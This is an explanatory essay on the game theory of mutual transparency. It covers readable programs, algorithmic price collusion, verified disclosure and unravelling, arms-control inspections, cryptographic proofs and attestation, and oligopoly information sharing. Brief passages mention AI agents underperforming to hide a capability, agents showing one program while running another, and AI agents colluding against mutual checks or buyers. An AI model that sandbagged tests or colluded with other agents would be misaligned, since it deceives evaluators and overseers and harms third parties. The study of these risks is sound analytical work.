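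Changing the names in a program's code may not do much to hide how it will behave. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave 12 models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time with the original code and 84.2% when random strings replaced all the names. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models probably read code better, but a model that misjudges one program in six can't safely trust every program that looks cooperative.

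### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Cooperation between programs that can read each other can harm outsiders. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both suspects stay silent, the police lose their witness. If two shops can read each other's pricing programs and keep prices high, both shops gain but their customers pay more. Whether mutual transparency is a Pareto improvement therefore depends on whether outsiders are counted. Duclaux and colleagues call the cooperation in their experiments collusion because they are concerned about AI agents that are supposed to check one another.

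*Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) models two firms that commit to pricing algorithms. Each firm can revise its algorithm at random times, after learning the other's. If customers arrive often and revisions are rare, the firms' joint profits end up close to a monopolist's in any equilibrium, once both have had a chance to revise.

Salcedo illustrates the mechanism with two firms that each charge a high or low price on each of two days. Their daily profits are the same as the suspects' payoffs. Each firm earns 2 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If only one undercuts, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. The first firm's algorithm starts low and then copies the second firm's previous price. The second firm reads this algorithm and can revise its own on the first day. Let μ be the probability that the first firm changes its algorithm before the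 second day.

- If the second firm charges the low price on the first day, it earns 1 that day. It earns 1 again on the second day, or at most 3 if the first firm has changed its algorithm. Its expected total is at most 1 + (1 − μ) + 3μ = 2 + 2μ.
- If it charges the high price on the first day and the low price on the second, it earns nothing at first. It then earns 3, or at least 1 if the first firm has changed its algorithm. Its expected total is at least 3(1 − μ) + μ = 3 − 2μ.

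The second firm therefore raises its price if μ is below 1/4. It gives up a day's profit because it can see that its rival will follow.

*Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) describes firms that repeatedly take turns revising their pricing algorithms. If one firm's algorithm always charges the low price, the other can switch to matching its rival's price at no cost, since both prices stay low for now. When the first firm next revises its algorithm, it sees that its rival will match any increase, so it starts matching too and raises its price, and both prices then stay high. Low prices don't last because the firms take turns, whereas in the suspects' game mutual testifying survived even when the programs were readable.

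Salcedo's result depends on each firm being able to decode the other's algorithm while that algorithm stays the same, and economists dispute how realistic this is. Lamba and Zhuk argue that a firm can learn its rival's algorithm without seeing the code. If the algorithm responds only to the firm's current price, the firm can learn it by trying each possible price once, so hiding the code doesn't prevent collusion. An algorithm with a long memory would be harder to learn this way.

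Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, criticise another assumption behind Salcedo's result, that firms revise their algorithms so rarely that they hardly care how a rival will respond to their next one. Even if firms gave that future response as much weight as their profits until then, an interest rate of 5% a year would imply one revision every 20 years. If firms revise five times a year, many outcomes are possible, including competitive prices. Lamba and Zhuk still find that some collusion is inevitable if each firm considers only its rival's current algorithm when it revises its own. They defend this restriction by arguing that the other equilibria they examined require implausibly complicated sequences of algorithms. In some of their collusive equilibria, one firm earns more than half of a monopolist's profit.

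Some evidence comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), quoted by Lamba and Zhuk, studied German petrol stations that adopted algorithmic pricing. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. Stations with no competitors saw no increase, which suggests that the algorithms weakened competition. The study doesn't show that the algorithms had decoded each other.

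Keeping code secret may not protect customers, because algorithms can also learn to collude from prices alone. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes an experiment in which two simple learning programs learned by trial and error to punish price cuts with much larger cuts of their own, and prices stayed high.

Hiding individual moves might do more to prevent collusion. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents built on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. In one two-agent game, each agent bids 0.5 in equilibrium and earns 0.5. If both cut their bids to 0.1, they get the same shares and earn 0.9 each, while the seller's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. The agents learned to lower their bids together, but their instructions had suggested doing so. Larger groups also lowered their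 bids when they could see each other's bids, but not when they saw only the total.

To Lamba and Zhuk, the kind of collusion they model seems to fall outside standard antitrust law because the firms never communicate directly. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that it counts as a tacit agreement, and that courts could tell firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without having to set prices or suppress public price information.

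## Verified disclosure: what silence reveals and how to reveal less

The programs that kept the two suspects silent had no private information to protect, because both suspects knew all the payoffs. Most agents do have private information, called their type, such as a price limit, a weak point or a level of skill, and must decide how much of it to prove. Saying nothing may not keep an agent's type secret, because a rival that knows the agent could easily prove something favourable will take silence to mean that there is nothing favourable to prove.

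### How silence unravels

Suppose a used bicycle is equally likely to be worth $20, $40, $60, $80 or $100. The seller knows the value, but buyers don't, and they bid the price up to their estimate of it. A free inspection gives the seller a certificate stating the value, which she can withhold but not fake.

If nobody shows a certificate, every bicycle sells for the average, $60. The seller of a $100 bicycle does better by showing hers. Buyers then know that a bicycle without a certificate isn't worth $100, so they pay only $50 for one. That gives the seller of an $80 bicycle even more reason to show her certificate, and the price of the remaining bicycles keeps falling as more sellers show theirs.

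| Bicycles with certificates | Price without a certificate | Best bicycle without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $100 |
| $100 | $50 | $80 |
| $80 and $100 | $40 | $60 |
| $60 to $100 | $30 | $40 |
| $40 to $100 | $20 | $20 |

The best bicycle without a certificate is worth more than the average uncertified one, so its seller gains by certifying it. This repeats until only the $20 bicycles are uncertified. The seller of a $20 bicycle gains nothing from a certificate, and buyers can tell what it is worth from her silence as surely as they could from a certificate.

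Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. Ali and colleagues distinguish it from the weaker argument that full disclosure is an equilibrium if buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Under the weaker argument, there may be other equilibria. Unravelling rules them out, because any group of silent sellers with different bicycles includes someone who would rather be identified.

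For this to work, certificates must be cheap and hard to fake. Buyers must know that the seller could have shown one, and must draw the right conclusion when she doesn't. The best of the silent sellers must also gain from being identified. The concert ticket buyer wouldn't have gained, because a seller who knew exactly how much he was willing to pay would have charged him that much.

Silence must also have a worst interpretation. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) cites a result by Jeanne Hagenbach and colleagues that guarantees full disclosure if the types that want to pass for one another don't form a loop. The bicycle sellers form no loop because each wants to pass only for someone with a better bicycle. The smuggler's two types do form one. He wants the patrol to think his buyer is in the south when the buyer is in the north, and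 vice versa, so the patrol learns nothing from his silence about the harbour.

An AI agent can prove that it has a capability more easily than that it lacks one. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) points out that an agent can hide a capability by underperforming, but can't necessarily fake one it lacks. A skilled agent can therefore prove its skill by passing a test, and rivals can treat a refusal to take the test as a sign that the agent lacks the skill. An agent can't prove it is harmless by failing a test, because a capable agent could fail on purpose.

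### Where the unravelling stops

Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that some sellers will stay silent if proof is costly. If a certificate costs $25, the seller of a $60 bicycle would keep only $35 after buying one. If she stays silent, as the sellers of $20 and $40 bicycles do, buyers will pay her $40, the average value of the three. Only the sellers of the two best kinds of bicycle then buy certificates. In another equilibrium, she buys a certificate too, because buyers expect her to and pay only $30 for a bicycle without one.

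*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that full disclosure remains possible unless the cost would leave some sellers with less than the worst type gets without disclosing. In the bicycle example, that happens when a certificate costs more than $20, because the seller of a $40 bicycle would then keep less than $20. The average price is $60 however many sellers disclose, so paying for certificates leaves sellers worse off as a group.

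Silence can also reveal less when others doubt that an agent has any proof, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half of all sellers, whatever their bicycles are worth, had no chance to get a free certificate, and buyers can't tell which sellers these are. Sellers with certificates for $20 or $40 can hide among them. A bicycle without a certificate then sells for about $51, so only certificates for $60 or more are worth showing. This hurts sellers of good bicycles who really have no certificate. An agent that wants to hide its type therefore doesn't have to give up its means of proof, as long as rivals doubt that it has any.

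Silence also helps if the other side isn't suspicious enough. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers, and they disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers trusted silent senders too much unless they got repeated feedback. In the bicycle market, buyers might offer $45 for a bicycle without a certificate. Sellers of $20 and $40 bicycles would then keep quiet, and buyers would overpay by $15 on average.

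According to *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), unravelling is often incomplete in practice, because sellers bury bad news, delay it or make their products hard to compare. The paper predicts the same for AI developers, who can choose which test results to publish in a model card, the document that describes a model to its users. A buyer can hold a missing result against the developer only if the buyer knows the test exists.

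Unravelling can stop even when proof is free and everyone is suitably suspicious. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example based on work by Giorgio Martini. In a simpler case, a contractor has a score for speed and a score for accuracy, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A client estimates both scores and pays according to the lower estimate. In one equilibrium, contractors disclose their scores only if both are above 0.38. Most of the rest score below 0.38 on one measure and above it on the other, so the group averages 0.38 on each. The client therefore pays each of them for a score of 0.38, which is more than they would get by disclosing, because their lower score is below that.

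### When proof of one fact exposes another

An agent that others can inspect may have a more serious reason to stay silent. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over some territory. Country A proposes a split. If Country B rejects it, they fight and the winner takes all the territory. Only B knows whether its army is weak or strong.

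Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. B would win with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong, and A thinks there is a 0.2 chance that B is strong. A weak B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, and a strong B expects 0.6. A therefore has two sensible offers. It can give B 0.6, which B accepts either way, and keep 0.4. Or it can offer 0.2, which only a weak B accepts. A then keeps 0.8 if B is weak and expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war if B is strong, an average of

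0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

A makes the low offer, and a strong B fights. The war destroys 0.2, although both sides would have preferred any split that gave B between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, A gambles in this way whenever the probability that B is strong is below

(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c_A + c_B),

where p_S and p_W are the chances that a strong and a weak B would win, and c_A and c_B are the costs of war. Here the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

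If B could prove its strength without revealing anything else, unravelling would prevent the war. A strong B would lose nothing by admitting inspectors, and A would then offer it 0.6. If B refused inspection, A would infer that B was weak.

But B also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army will learn which. Suppose that in a surprise attack on the right place, A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.15, while in an attack on the wrong place, A loses 0.2. A won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.05 on average. A would attack after an inspection, leaving a strong B with 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. A strong B can get 0.6 by keeping the inspectors out and fighting, so it refuses. A weak B refuses too, so A learns nothing about the army from the refusal.

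DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to face a more complex version of the bicycle seller's problem with the latch and her $50 minimum. If an agent must share all of a neural network's parameters to prove one fact, and the network has no cleanly separated parts, a rival may find something else in it to exploit.

### Disclosing only to a rival that is bound to a deal

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is a device that makes disclosure conditional. B's device admits the inspectors only if A's device already binds A to a stated agreement. The agreement might give B 0.65 if the inspectors find a strong army and 0.2 if they find a weak one, and forbid A from attacking the weak point. If A submits any other device, B keeps the inspectors out and responds as it would have anyway, or more harshly.

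When B is strong, B gets 0.65 instead of 0.6, and A gets 0.35 instead of 0.2. A weak B still gets 0.2. On average, A gets 0.71 instead of 0.68. The commitment has to be binding, because once A had seen everything, it would prefer to offer 0.6 and attack the weak point, which would give it 0.5.

| What B can do | A's payoff if B is strong | Strong B's payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove nothing | 0.2 | 0.6 | War |
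| Admit inspectors who see everything | 0.2 | 0.6 | B refuses, then war |
| Prove its strength alone | 0.4 | 0.6 | Peace |
| Disclose only to a bound rival | 0.35 | 0.65 | Peace |

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, a result that describes every payoff players can get in equilibrium. With conditional devices, a set of average payoffs is possible in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the players could achieve it by acting together with full knowledge of one another's types. Second, each type of each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their best to punish it while hiding their own types from it. Players still use opacity to punish anyone who won't join the agreement.

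The theorem guarantees that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that the players will choose it or that both will gain from having the devices. In the paper's version of the deal, B's share equals its chance of winning, which is 0.3 or 0.7 here. A would then average 0.62, less than the 0.68 it gets with no disclosure. The deal is still an equilibrium, because if B responded to every other device with war, A could get no more than 0.52.

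The deal above depends on proof as well as commitment. In 2013 Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem for players who can make conditional commitments but can't prove their types. They can reach only agreements under which nobody gains by lying. This rules out the deal above, because a weak B would claim to be strong. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes the same restriction, so it doesn't rule out efficient deals between agents that can disclose conditionally.

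Another example shows how much the players can gain. Two firms bid for a prize, and both pay their bids whether they win or lose. Each firm privately knows its value for the prize, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In an equilibrium where neither firm discloses its value, a firm with value s bids s²/2. It wins with probability s, so it expects

s × s − s²/2 = s²/2.

With conditional devices, the firms can show each other their values. The one with the higher value then bids a tiny amount, and the other bids nothing. A firm with value s expects to gain almost s², twice as much as before. Even the losing firm is better off, because it no longer pays for a losing bid. But anyone else collecting the bids loses nearly all of that income, much as customers lose when two shops' programs keep prices high.

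The devices in the theorem have to recognise each other exactly, which makes them as fragile as the suspects' matching programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's simulating program to cover disclosure. With a small probability, ε, their version discloses its type and keeps to the deal without checking what the other side's program would do. All the programs draw on a shared source of random numbers, so their simulations stop together, even with three or more players. The drawback is that a program sometimes discloses to a rival that won't keep to the deal. A player who submits a different program can gain at most

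ū × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where ū is the largest payoff available in the game. If ε is 1%, that is about 2% of ū.

### Inspectors and arms control

Real countries face the problem in the war example. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an arms control deal must let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their own country would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose a country won't cheat if inspectors visit at least 60% of its sites, but the inspecting country would rather attack once it has seen 40% of them. Then no amount of inspection will work. If the inspecting country would attack only after seeing 80%, inspecting anything from 60% to 80% will work.

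Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave away no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and even if inspectors missed some violations. On this account, fear of cheating alone can't explain the lack of agreements, because enough inspection would remove that fear.

Iraq's dispute with the United States fits the theory well. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, because inspections could also expose how Saddam Hussein was protected. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded him, and he lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials reasoned like buyers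 in the bicycle market and took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons.

Coe and Vaynman, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, say that no evidence supports the common belief that Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing. His remark to the FBI about looking weak to Iran seems to be some evidence for it, though he made it after he had lost the war.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies, because only inspections could have verified one. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

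The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how countries can relax the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it couldn't accept them itself. It later proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that revealed whether a missile leaving it was banned, but not the technical details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides thought the arrangement was good enough. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to cover different periods and weapons, so they show that the trade-off can block agreements, but not how often it does.

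### Ways to prove one fact

Software agents might be able to do what the missile sensor did. The simplest method is to have someone trustworthy check a single fact. The bicycle seller could show the buyer a mechanic's signed report on the latch without revealing her agent's instructions. Digital versions of this are becoming common. EU countries have until the end of 2026 to offer their citizens a digital identity wallet that can share one officially signed fact, such as being over 18, without showing the rest of a document.

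Both sides have to believe that a trusted inspector will report honestly and keep everything else secret. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could in principle remove the trade-off in arms control, but a country may fear that its rival will infiltrate the inspectors, as the CIA did in Iraq.

A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent prove a fact about a secret number without showing the number to an inspector. For a simple fact, such as that the number is above 60, an ordinary computer can produce a proof in a fraction of a second. In 2025 Google began adding such proofs to its Wallet app so that people could prove their age without revealing who they are. But the proof only covers the number the agent supplies. Someone credible must first vouch that this number is the buyer's real limit or a country's real strength.

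Proofs about whole AI models take far longer. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues took up to 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given result, without revealing its weights. In 2025 Wenjie Qu and colleagues did the same for GPT-2, a model roughly a hundred times smaller, in under 25 seconds. Such a proof confirms a single calculation but doesn't establish that the model would keep a promise in every situation, which is what a rival would most like to know.

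Secure computation lets two parties calculate a result from their secrets without revealing those secrets to each other. Two agents could find out whether the buyer's limit is above the seller's and learn nothing else. Comparing two numbers this way is quick, but running a large neural network is slow. In 2023 Ye Dong and colleagues needed about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. The agents could also enter false limits, so here too someone may have to vouch for them.

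DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two approaches for agents. The owner could build the agent in separate parts, so that a rival can read the code that governs its strategy but not its private information. Or each agent could place a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment, where the copies can read each other completely but can't act on anything outside. The copies report what the agents' devices have decided to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other side's device has refused to disclose, the environment deletes everything inside it.

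### Is it the real code?

None of this works if an agent shows its rival one program and runs another. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this a practical obstacle to any agreement between programs that read each other. Alice faced the same danger with the company's money manager. Country A, for example, could submit a device programmed not to attack while its generals prepare to ignore it.

Part of the problem is easy to solve. The company can publish a digital fingerprint of its program, a short string of characters calculated from the code, which changes if anyone alters the code. Alice can then check that the code she reads matches the fingerprint, but she still doesn't know whether the company's computer is running it.

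Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement that identifies it, and Nvidia's recent AI chips extend this protection to large models. A rival that relies on such a statement has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's physical security. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract its secret keys and forge these statements. The agent's owner, whom the rival has most reason to suspect, may well have that access. Running both agents in a data centre that neither owner controls would help, but both sides would again need to trust a third party.

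Even if the program is genuine, its owner might switch it off after the deal, or have a second agent that does what the first has promised not to do. Country A's device would have to bind everyone who could order an attack. A rival can check much more when an agent can act only through one account or one machine.

### Why capable agents might still not disclose

Conditional disclosure would always make a peaceful outcome possible, so agents that can't reach one must either be unable to use it or fail to settle on the same deal. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, discusses why this might happen even to AGIs, AI systems at least as capable as people at most tasks. Such systems might be able to redesign themselves, or build successors, so that others could verify their intentions.

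An agent might need time to make itself readable, however, and could fall dangerously behind if its rivals gained power in the meantime. Clifton thinks this is most likely early on, when several AI systems are improving quickly. Systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they could examine a rival's inner workings or design a trustworthy successor, in which case they would be little better than people at avoiding war.

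The last reason would apply even to very advanced systems. An agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that no short proof can capture it. A rival would have to simulate the agent's behavior in many situations, which would take a lot of computation, and might still be unsure that the agent had disclosed its real private information.

Partial progress could make matters worse. Clifton warns that agents whose commitments become more credible may threaten one another more often, and that the losses from failed threats could outweigh the benefit of avoiding other conflicts.

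## Who would agree to mutual transparency, and at what moment

Two agents that can prove facts about themselves still have to agree to do so, and an agent may decide differently once it knows what those facts are. Economists call these facts the agent's type. They call a decision ex ante if the agent makes it before learning its own type, and interim if it knows its own type but not its rival's. They have studied the difference closely in competing firms deciding whether to share information about their costs or their market.

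### Two firms with private costs

Suppose two firms make identical goods. Each chooses its output without seeing the other's choice, and the price is *a* minus their total output. The average cost of a unit is *a* − 30, and each firm's own cost is equally likely to be 3 above or 3 below that, whatever the other's cost is. Let *m* be *a* minus a firm's unit cost, so *m* is 33 for a low-cost firm and 27 for a high-cost one.

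A firm that produces q and expects its rival to produce r expects a profit of

(m − r − q)q.

This is highest when q = (m − r)/2, and the profit is then q².

If neither firm reveals its cost, each expects the other to produce the average amount, r. Since m averages 30, r = (30 − r)/2, so r is 10. A low-cost firm makes 11.5 units and earns 132.25 on average, while a high-cost firm makes 8.5 and earns 72.25. Before a firm knows its cost, it expects to earn the average of these two profits, 102.25.

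If the firms tell each other their costs, each can work out exactly how much the other will produce. Each firm then produces (2m − m′)/3 units, where m is its own figure and m′ is its rival's, and its profit is again the square of its output.

| | Output against low-cost rival | Output against high-cost rival | Expected profit, sharing | Expected profit, not sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost firm | 11 | 13 | 145 | 132.25 |
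| High-cost firm | 7 | 9 | 65 | 72.25 |
| Before knowing its cost | | | 105 | 102.25 |

Before learning their own costs (ex ante), both firms agree to share cost information, because each expects to gain 2.75. Once each firm knows its own cost but not its rival's (the interim stage), a low-cost firm still agrees, but a high-cost firm refuses because it would lose 7.25. The high-cost firm would benefit from secretly learning its rival's cost, and would still gain 1 if the rival knew it had that information. But it would lose 8.25 by revealing its own cost, because a rival that knows it faces a weak competitor produces more.

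A firm may have some idea of its own cost and still agree to share. If its rival still thinks the firm has a 50% chance of being low-cost, the firm gains from sharing as long as it puts that chance above about 36%.

A high-cost firm may not be able to keep its costs secret by refusing to share them. If firms can prove their costs, rivals will infer that a silent firm has high costs, as happened with the bicycle sellers, according to Currarini and Feri in *Information sharing in oligopoly*. But the firm still hasn't agreed to transparency.

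The same is true outside markets. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, show that whether an arrangement counts as efficient depends on when one judges people's welfare. They give an example of an arrangement that nobody could improve on, given people's incentives to misreport what they know, but that everyone might still vote to abandon. They also prove that some efficient arrangements can withstand such a vote. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, examines how the timing of a commitment limits what contracts can achieve.

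### The customers' side

The two firms' customers would oppose the deal. When total output is Q, the last buyer values the good at its price and the first values it at Q more, so buyers gain Q²/2 in total. Without sharing, total output is 23 if both firms have low costs, 20 if their costs differ and 17 if both have high costs, and buyers gain 202.25 on average. With sharing, the three outputs are 22, 20 and 18, and buyers gain 201 on average. Average output is 20 either way, but it varies more without sharing, and buyers benefit from that variation because they buy most when the good is cheap.

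Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, finds the same pattern for any number of firms that choose quantities and face linear demand. Sharing cost information shifts production to the firms with lower costs, so total welfare rises even though consumers lose. In the example, the firms together gain 5.5 and their customers lose 1.25.

Customers lose here without any collusion, but regulators also worry about collusion, which shops' programs can achieve by reading each other's prices. Vives (2006), in *Information Sharing*, describes a British trade association whose members could identify most individual tractor sales. The European Commission ruled against the exchange in 1992, reasoning that a firm could manage with its own data and industry totals. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warned in 2026 that even aggregated data may matter for competition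 if firms can infer from it what their rivals are doing. If there are only two firms, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own figure.

### How the answer reverses

Before learning their costs, the firms in the example would each commit to sharing them, even without a deal. Revealing its own cost raises a firm's expected profit by 1.75, whether or not the other firm does the same. That changes if the private information is about demand, or if firms set prices and let customers decide how much to buy.

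Suppose both firms have the same known cost, and each has researched half of the customers. Each firm's finding is equally likely to raise or lower *a* by 3, and *a* is the same for both. In the price-setting cases, a firm's unit sales equal 20 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and its cost averages 10 a unit. News about demand shifts both firms' sales by 3, and private costs again vary by 3. The next table gives a firm's expected profit if each firm decides whether to share before seeing its own information, and both know who is sharing.

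| Private information and form of competition | Neither shares | Firm shares alone | Firm only listens | Both share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cost, quantities | 102.25 | 104 | 103.25 | 105 |
| Common demand, quantities | 102.25 | 101 | 103.25 | 102 |
| Common demand, quantities, less similar goods | 146.25 | 145.44 | 147.69 | 146.88 |
| Common demand, prices | 102.25 | 104 | 106.25 | 108 |
| Own cost, prices | 102.25 | 101.96 | 102.41 | 102.12 |

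When firms choose quantities, a rival that learns a firm's cost is low expects that firm to produce a lot, so it cuts its own output by 1 unit. If the rival learns the cost is high, it produces 1 unit more. The firm gains on average from the rival knowing its cost, because the rival cuts output when the firm has the most to sell.

News about demand has the opposite effect, because the rival can also use it to decide how much to produce. A firm that keeps good news to itself produces 1.5 more units. If it shares the news, both firms produce 1 more, and the rival's extra output pushes the price down when the firm wants to expand. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) proved that the only equilibrium in such a market is for no firm to share.

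When firms compete by setting prices, a firm that learns demand is high benefits if its rival learns it too. A firm that keeps the news to itself raises its price by 1.5, while two firms that both know it raise theirs by 2 each. Neither loses many customers to the other, and both earn more. For this reason, *Duopoly Information Equilibrium* (Vives, 1984) found that firms selling competing goods should share demand information if they set prices and conceal it if they set quantities. Both results reverse if the goods are complements, such as printers and ink.

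The answer reverses again when firms' costs are private. A price-setting rival that learns a firm's cost is low expects a low price and cuts its own by 0.4. If it learns the cost is high, it raises its price by 0.4. The cut hurts the firm more than the rise helps, because a low-cost firm has more sales and a bigger margin to lose. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, showed that concealing costs is therefore best when there are two firms. Raith (1996), in *Product Differentiation, Uncertainty and Price Coordination in Oligopoly*, thought this result could fail in larger markets, but Hornig and Stadler, in *No Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found an error in his calculation and showed that the result holds for any number of firms.

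Price competition also changes which firm refuses at the interim stage, when each firm knows only its own cost. A firm that reveals a high cost raises its expected profit from 72.25 to 73.96, but one that reveals a low cost lowers it from 132.25 to 129.96, so the low-cost firm refuses. A strong agent can therefore have more reason to hide than a weak one.

Raith's general model, which covers nearly all the earlier ones, suggests that whether a secret is about costs or demand matters less than whether it reveals anything about the rival's own position. An AI agent that manages a firm's production might hold both kinds of secret. In the quantity-setting example, revealing only the firm's cost would gain the firm 1.75, while handing over a complete copy of the agent, including its market research, would gain just 0.5.

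### When each refuses and both lose

The third row of the table is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The goods are less similar, so a unit sold by the rival lowers a firm's price only half as much as a unit of its own. Sharing a finding costs a firm 0.81, because its rival responds by changing its output in the same direction, but the finding is worth 1.44 to the rival. Each firm does better by keeping quiet whatever the other does, although each would gain 0.63 if both shared.

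When the goods are identical, sharing the same finding costs the firm 1.25 and is worth only 1 to the rival, so there is no joint gain from sharing it. In this example, exchanging findings is worthwhile only if a rival's unit has less than about 83% of the effect of a firm's own unit.

The dilemma disappears under a rule that no firm can read another without being read itself. The firms then choose between 146.25 and 146.88, and both accept. Kirby (1988), in *Trade Associations as Information Exchange Mechanisms*, found that steeply rising production costs can have the same effect as less similar goods. Firms that share demand information only with those who reciprocate are then all better off, as are consumers. *Trade Association Disclosure Rules, Incentives to Share Information, and Welfare* shows that in markets where no single firm can affect the total, firms keep their reason to contribute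 data to a trade association if it excludes non-contributors, but lose it if the association shares the data with everyone.

Reciprocal deals can also include only part of a market. Currarini and Feri (2007), in *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, find that pairs of firms may agree to share information with each other even when they would not share it with everyone. If firms' forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction, two firms that share theirs learn something about what the others will do without revealing anything to them. Two AI agents might similarly be transparent to each other while staying opaque to the rest of a market.

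### Getting everyone to agree

An AI agent's designer may be able to consent to transparency before anyone knows the agent's type. A company that sells one production agent to many manufacturers doesn't know which of them will have high costs in a given month, so it can judge readability by the average result. The manufacturers will know their own costs, and if they can switch readability off, those with high costs will do so and the designer's choice will achieve nothing. The designer would have to make readability permanent before the sale and let rivals verify that it can't be changed. A designer who builds an agent for one manufacturer, and knows that manufacturer has high costs, is already at the interim stage.

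Firms are sometimes willing to share private information even after they have seen it. Natarajan, Kostamis and Mersereau study two firms that each see a signal of high or low demand and then decide whether to share it. Under certain conditions, firms want to share the signal whether it is high or low.

When transparency would leave one party worse off, the party that gains can compensate it. Suppose the two quantity-setting firms with private costs agree that whenever their costs differ, the low-cost firm pays the other 20. Each firm has an even chance of facing a rival of the other type, so a high-cost firm now expects 65 + 10 = 75 from sharing and a low-cost firm expects 145 − 10 = 135. Both would get less by refusing, so both agree even though they already know their own costs. Any payment from 14.5 to 25.5 would work.

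A payment of 20 also makes proof unnecessary, because neither type of firm would then gain by lying about its costs. Vives points out that firms usually can't communicate their costs just by stating them, because every firm that chooses quantities would like to look like a low-cost one. Without the payment, a high-cost firm that passed itself off as low-cost would expect 82 instead of 65. With the payment, it would expect 72 if it lied and 75 if it was honest. A low-cost firm that claimed high costs to collect the payment would expect 132, compared with 135 if it was honest.

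Payments can't persuade anyone to be read in a zero-sum game, because there is no joint gain to fund them. They could work in the concert ticket example. If the seller can read what the ticket is worth to the buyer, she gains 1/4 on average and he loses 1/8. Before he knows his value, she could buy the right to read his agent at any price between those amounts, and both would expect to gain. After he knows it, a buyer who values the ticket at 1 would want at least 1/2, which is more than she gains on average. An agent's designer could therefore sell readability in advance on terms that some owners would reject once they knew their values.

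The order of the exchange also matters. Suppose one firm in the third row of the table sends its finding first. The other firm can read it and send nothing back, in which case the second firm gets 147.69 and the first gets 145.44. Sending the data in a hundred small pieces limits what a firm can lose if the other stops, but if both know which piece is the last, neither has a reason to send it. Neither then has a reason to send the piece before it, and so on back to the first. A trusted intermediary could hold both findings and release them together. For agents, the sealed environment that DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest could do this.

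Firms that expect to meet again may not need an intermediary. If each permanently stops sharing information once the other withholds it, a firm that cheats gains 0.81 once and loses 0.63 in every later round. Honest exchange is therefore better than cheating if the chance of another round is always at least 56%. The threat of losing future exchanges does not deter an owner who can abandon an agent and return under a new name.

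Someone also has to enforce the terms. Once the two firms know each other's costs, the low-cost firm would rather keep its 20, and either might report a false cost if the payment were set badly. Vives notes that trade associations can audit what their members report. For AI agents, the audits would have to continue after the exchange, because otherwise a designer could read everyone else's program and then secretly replace its own.
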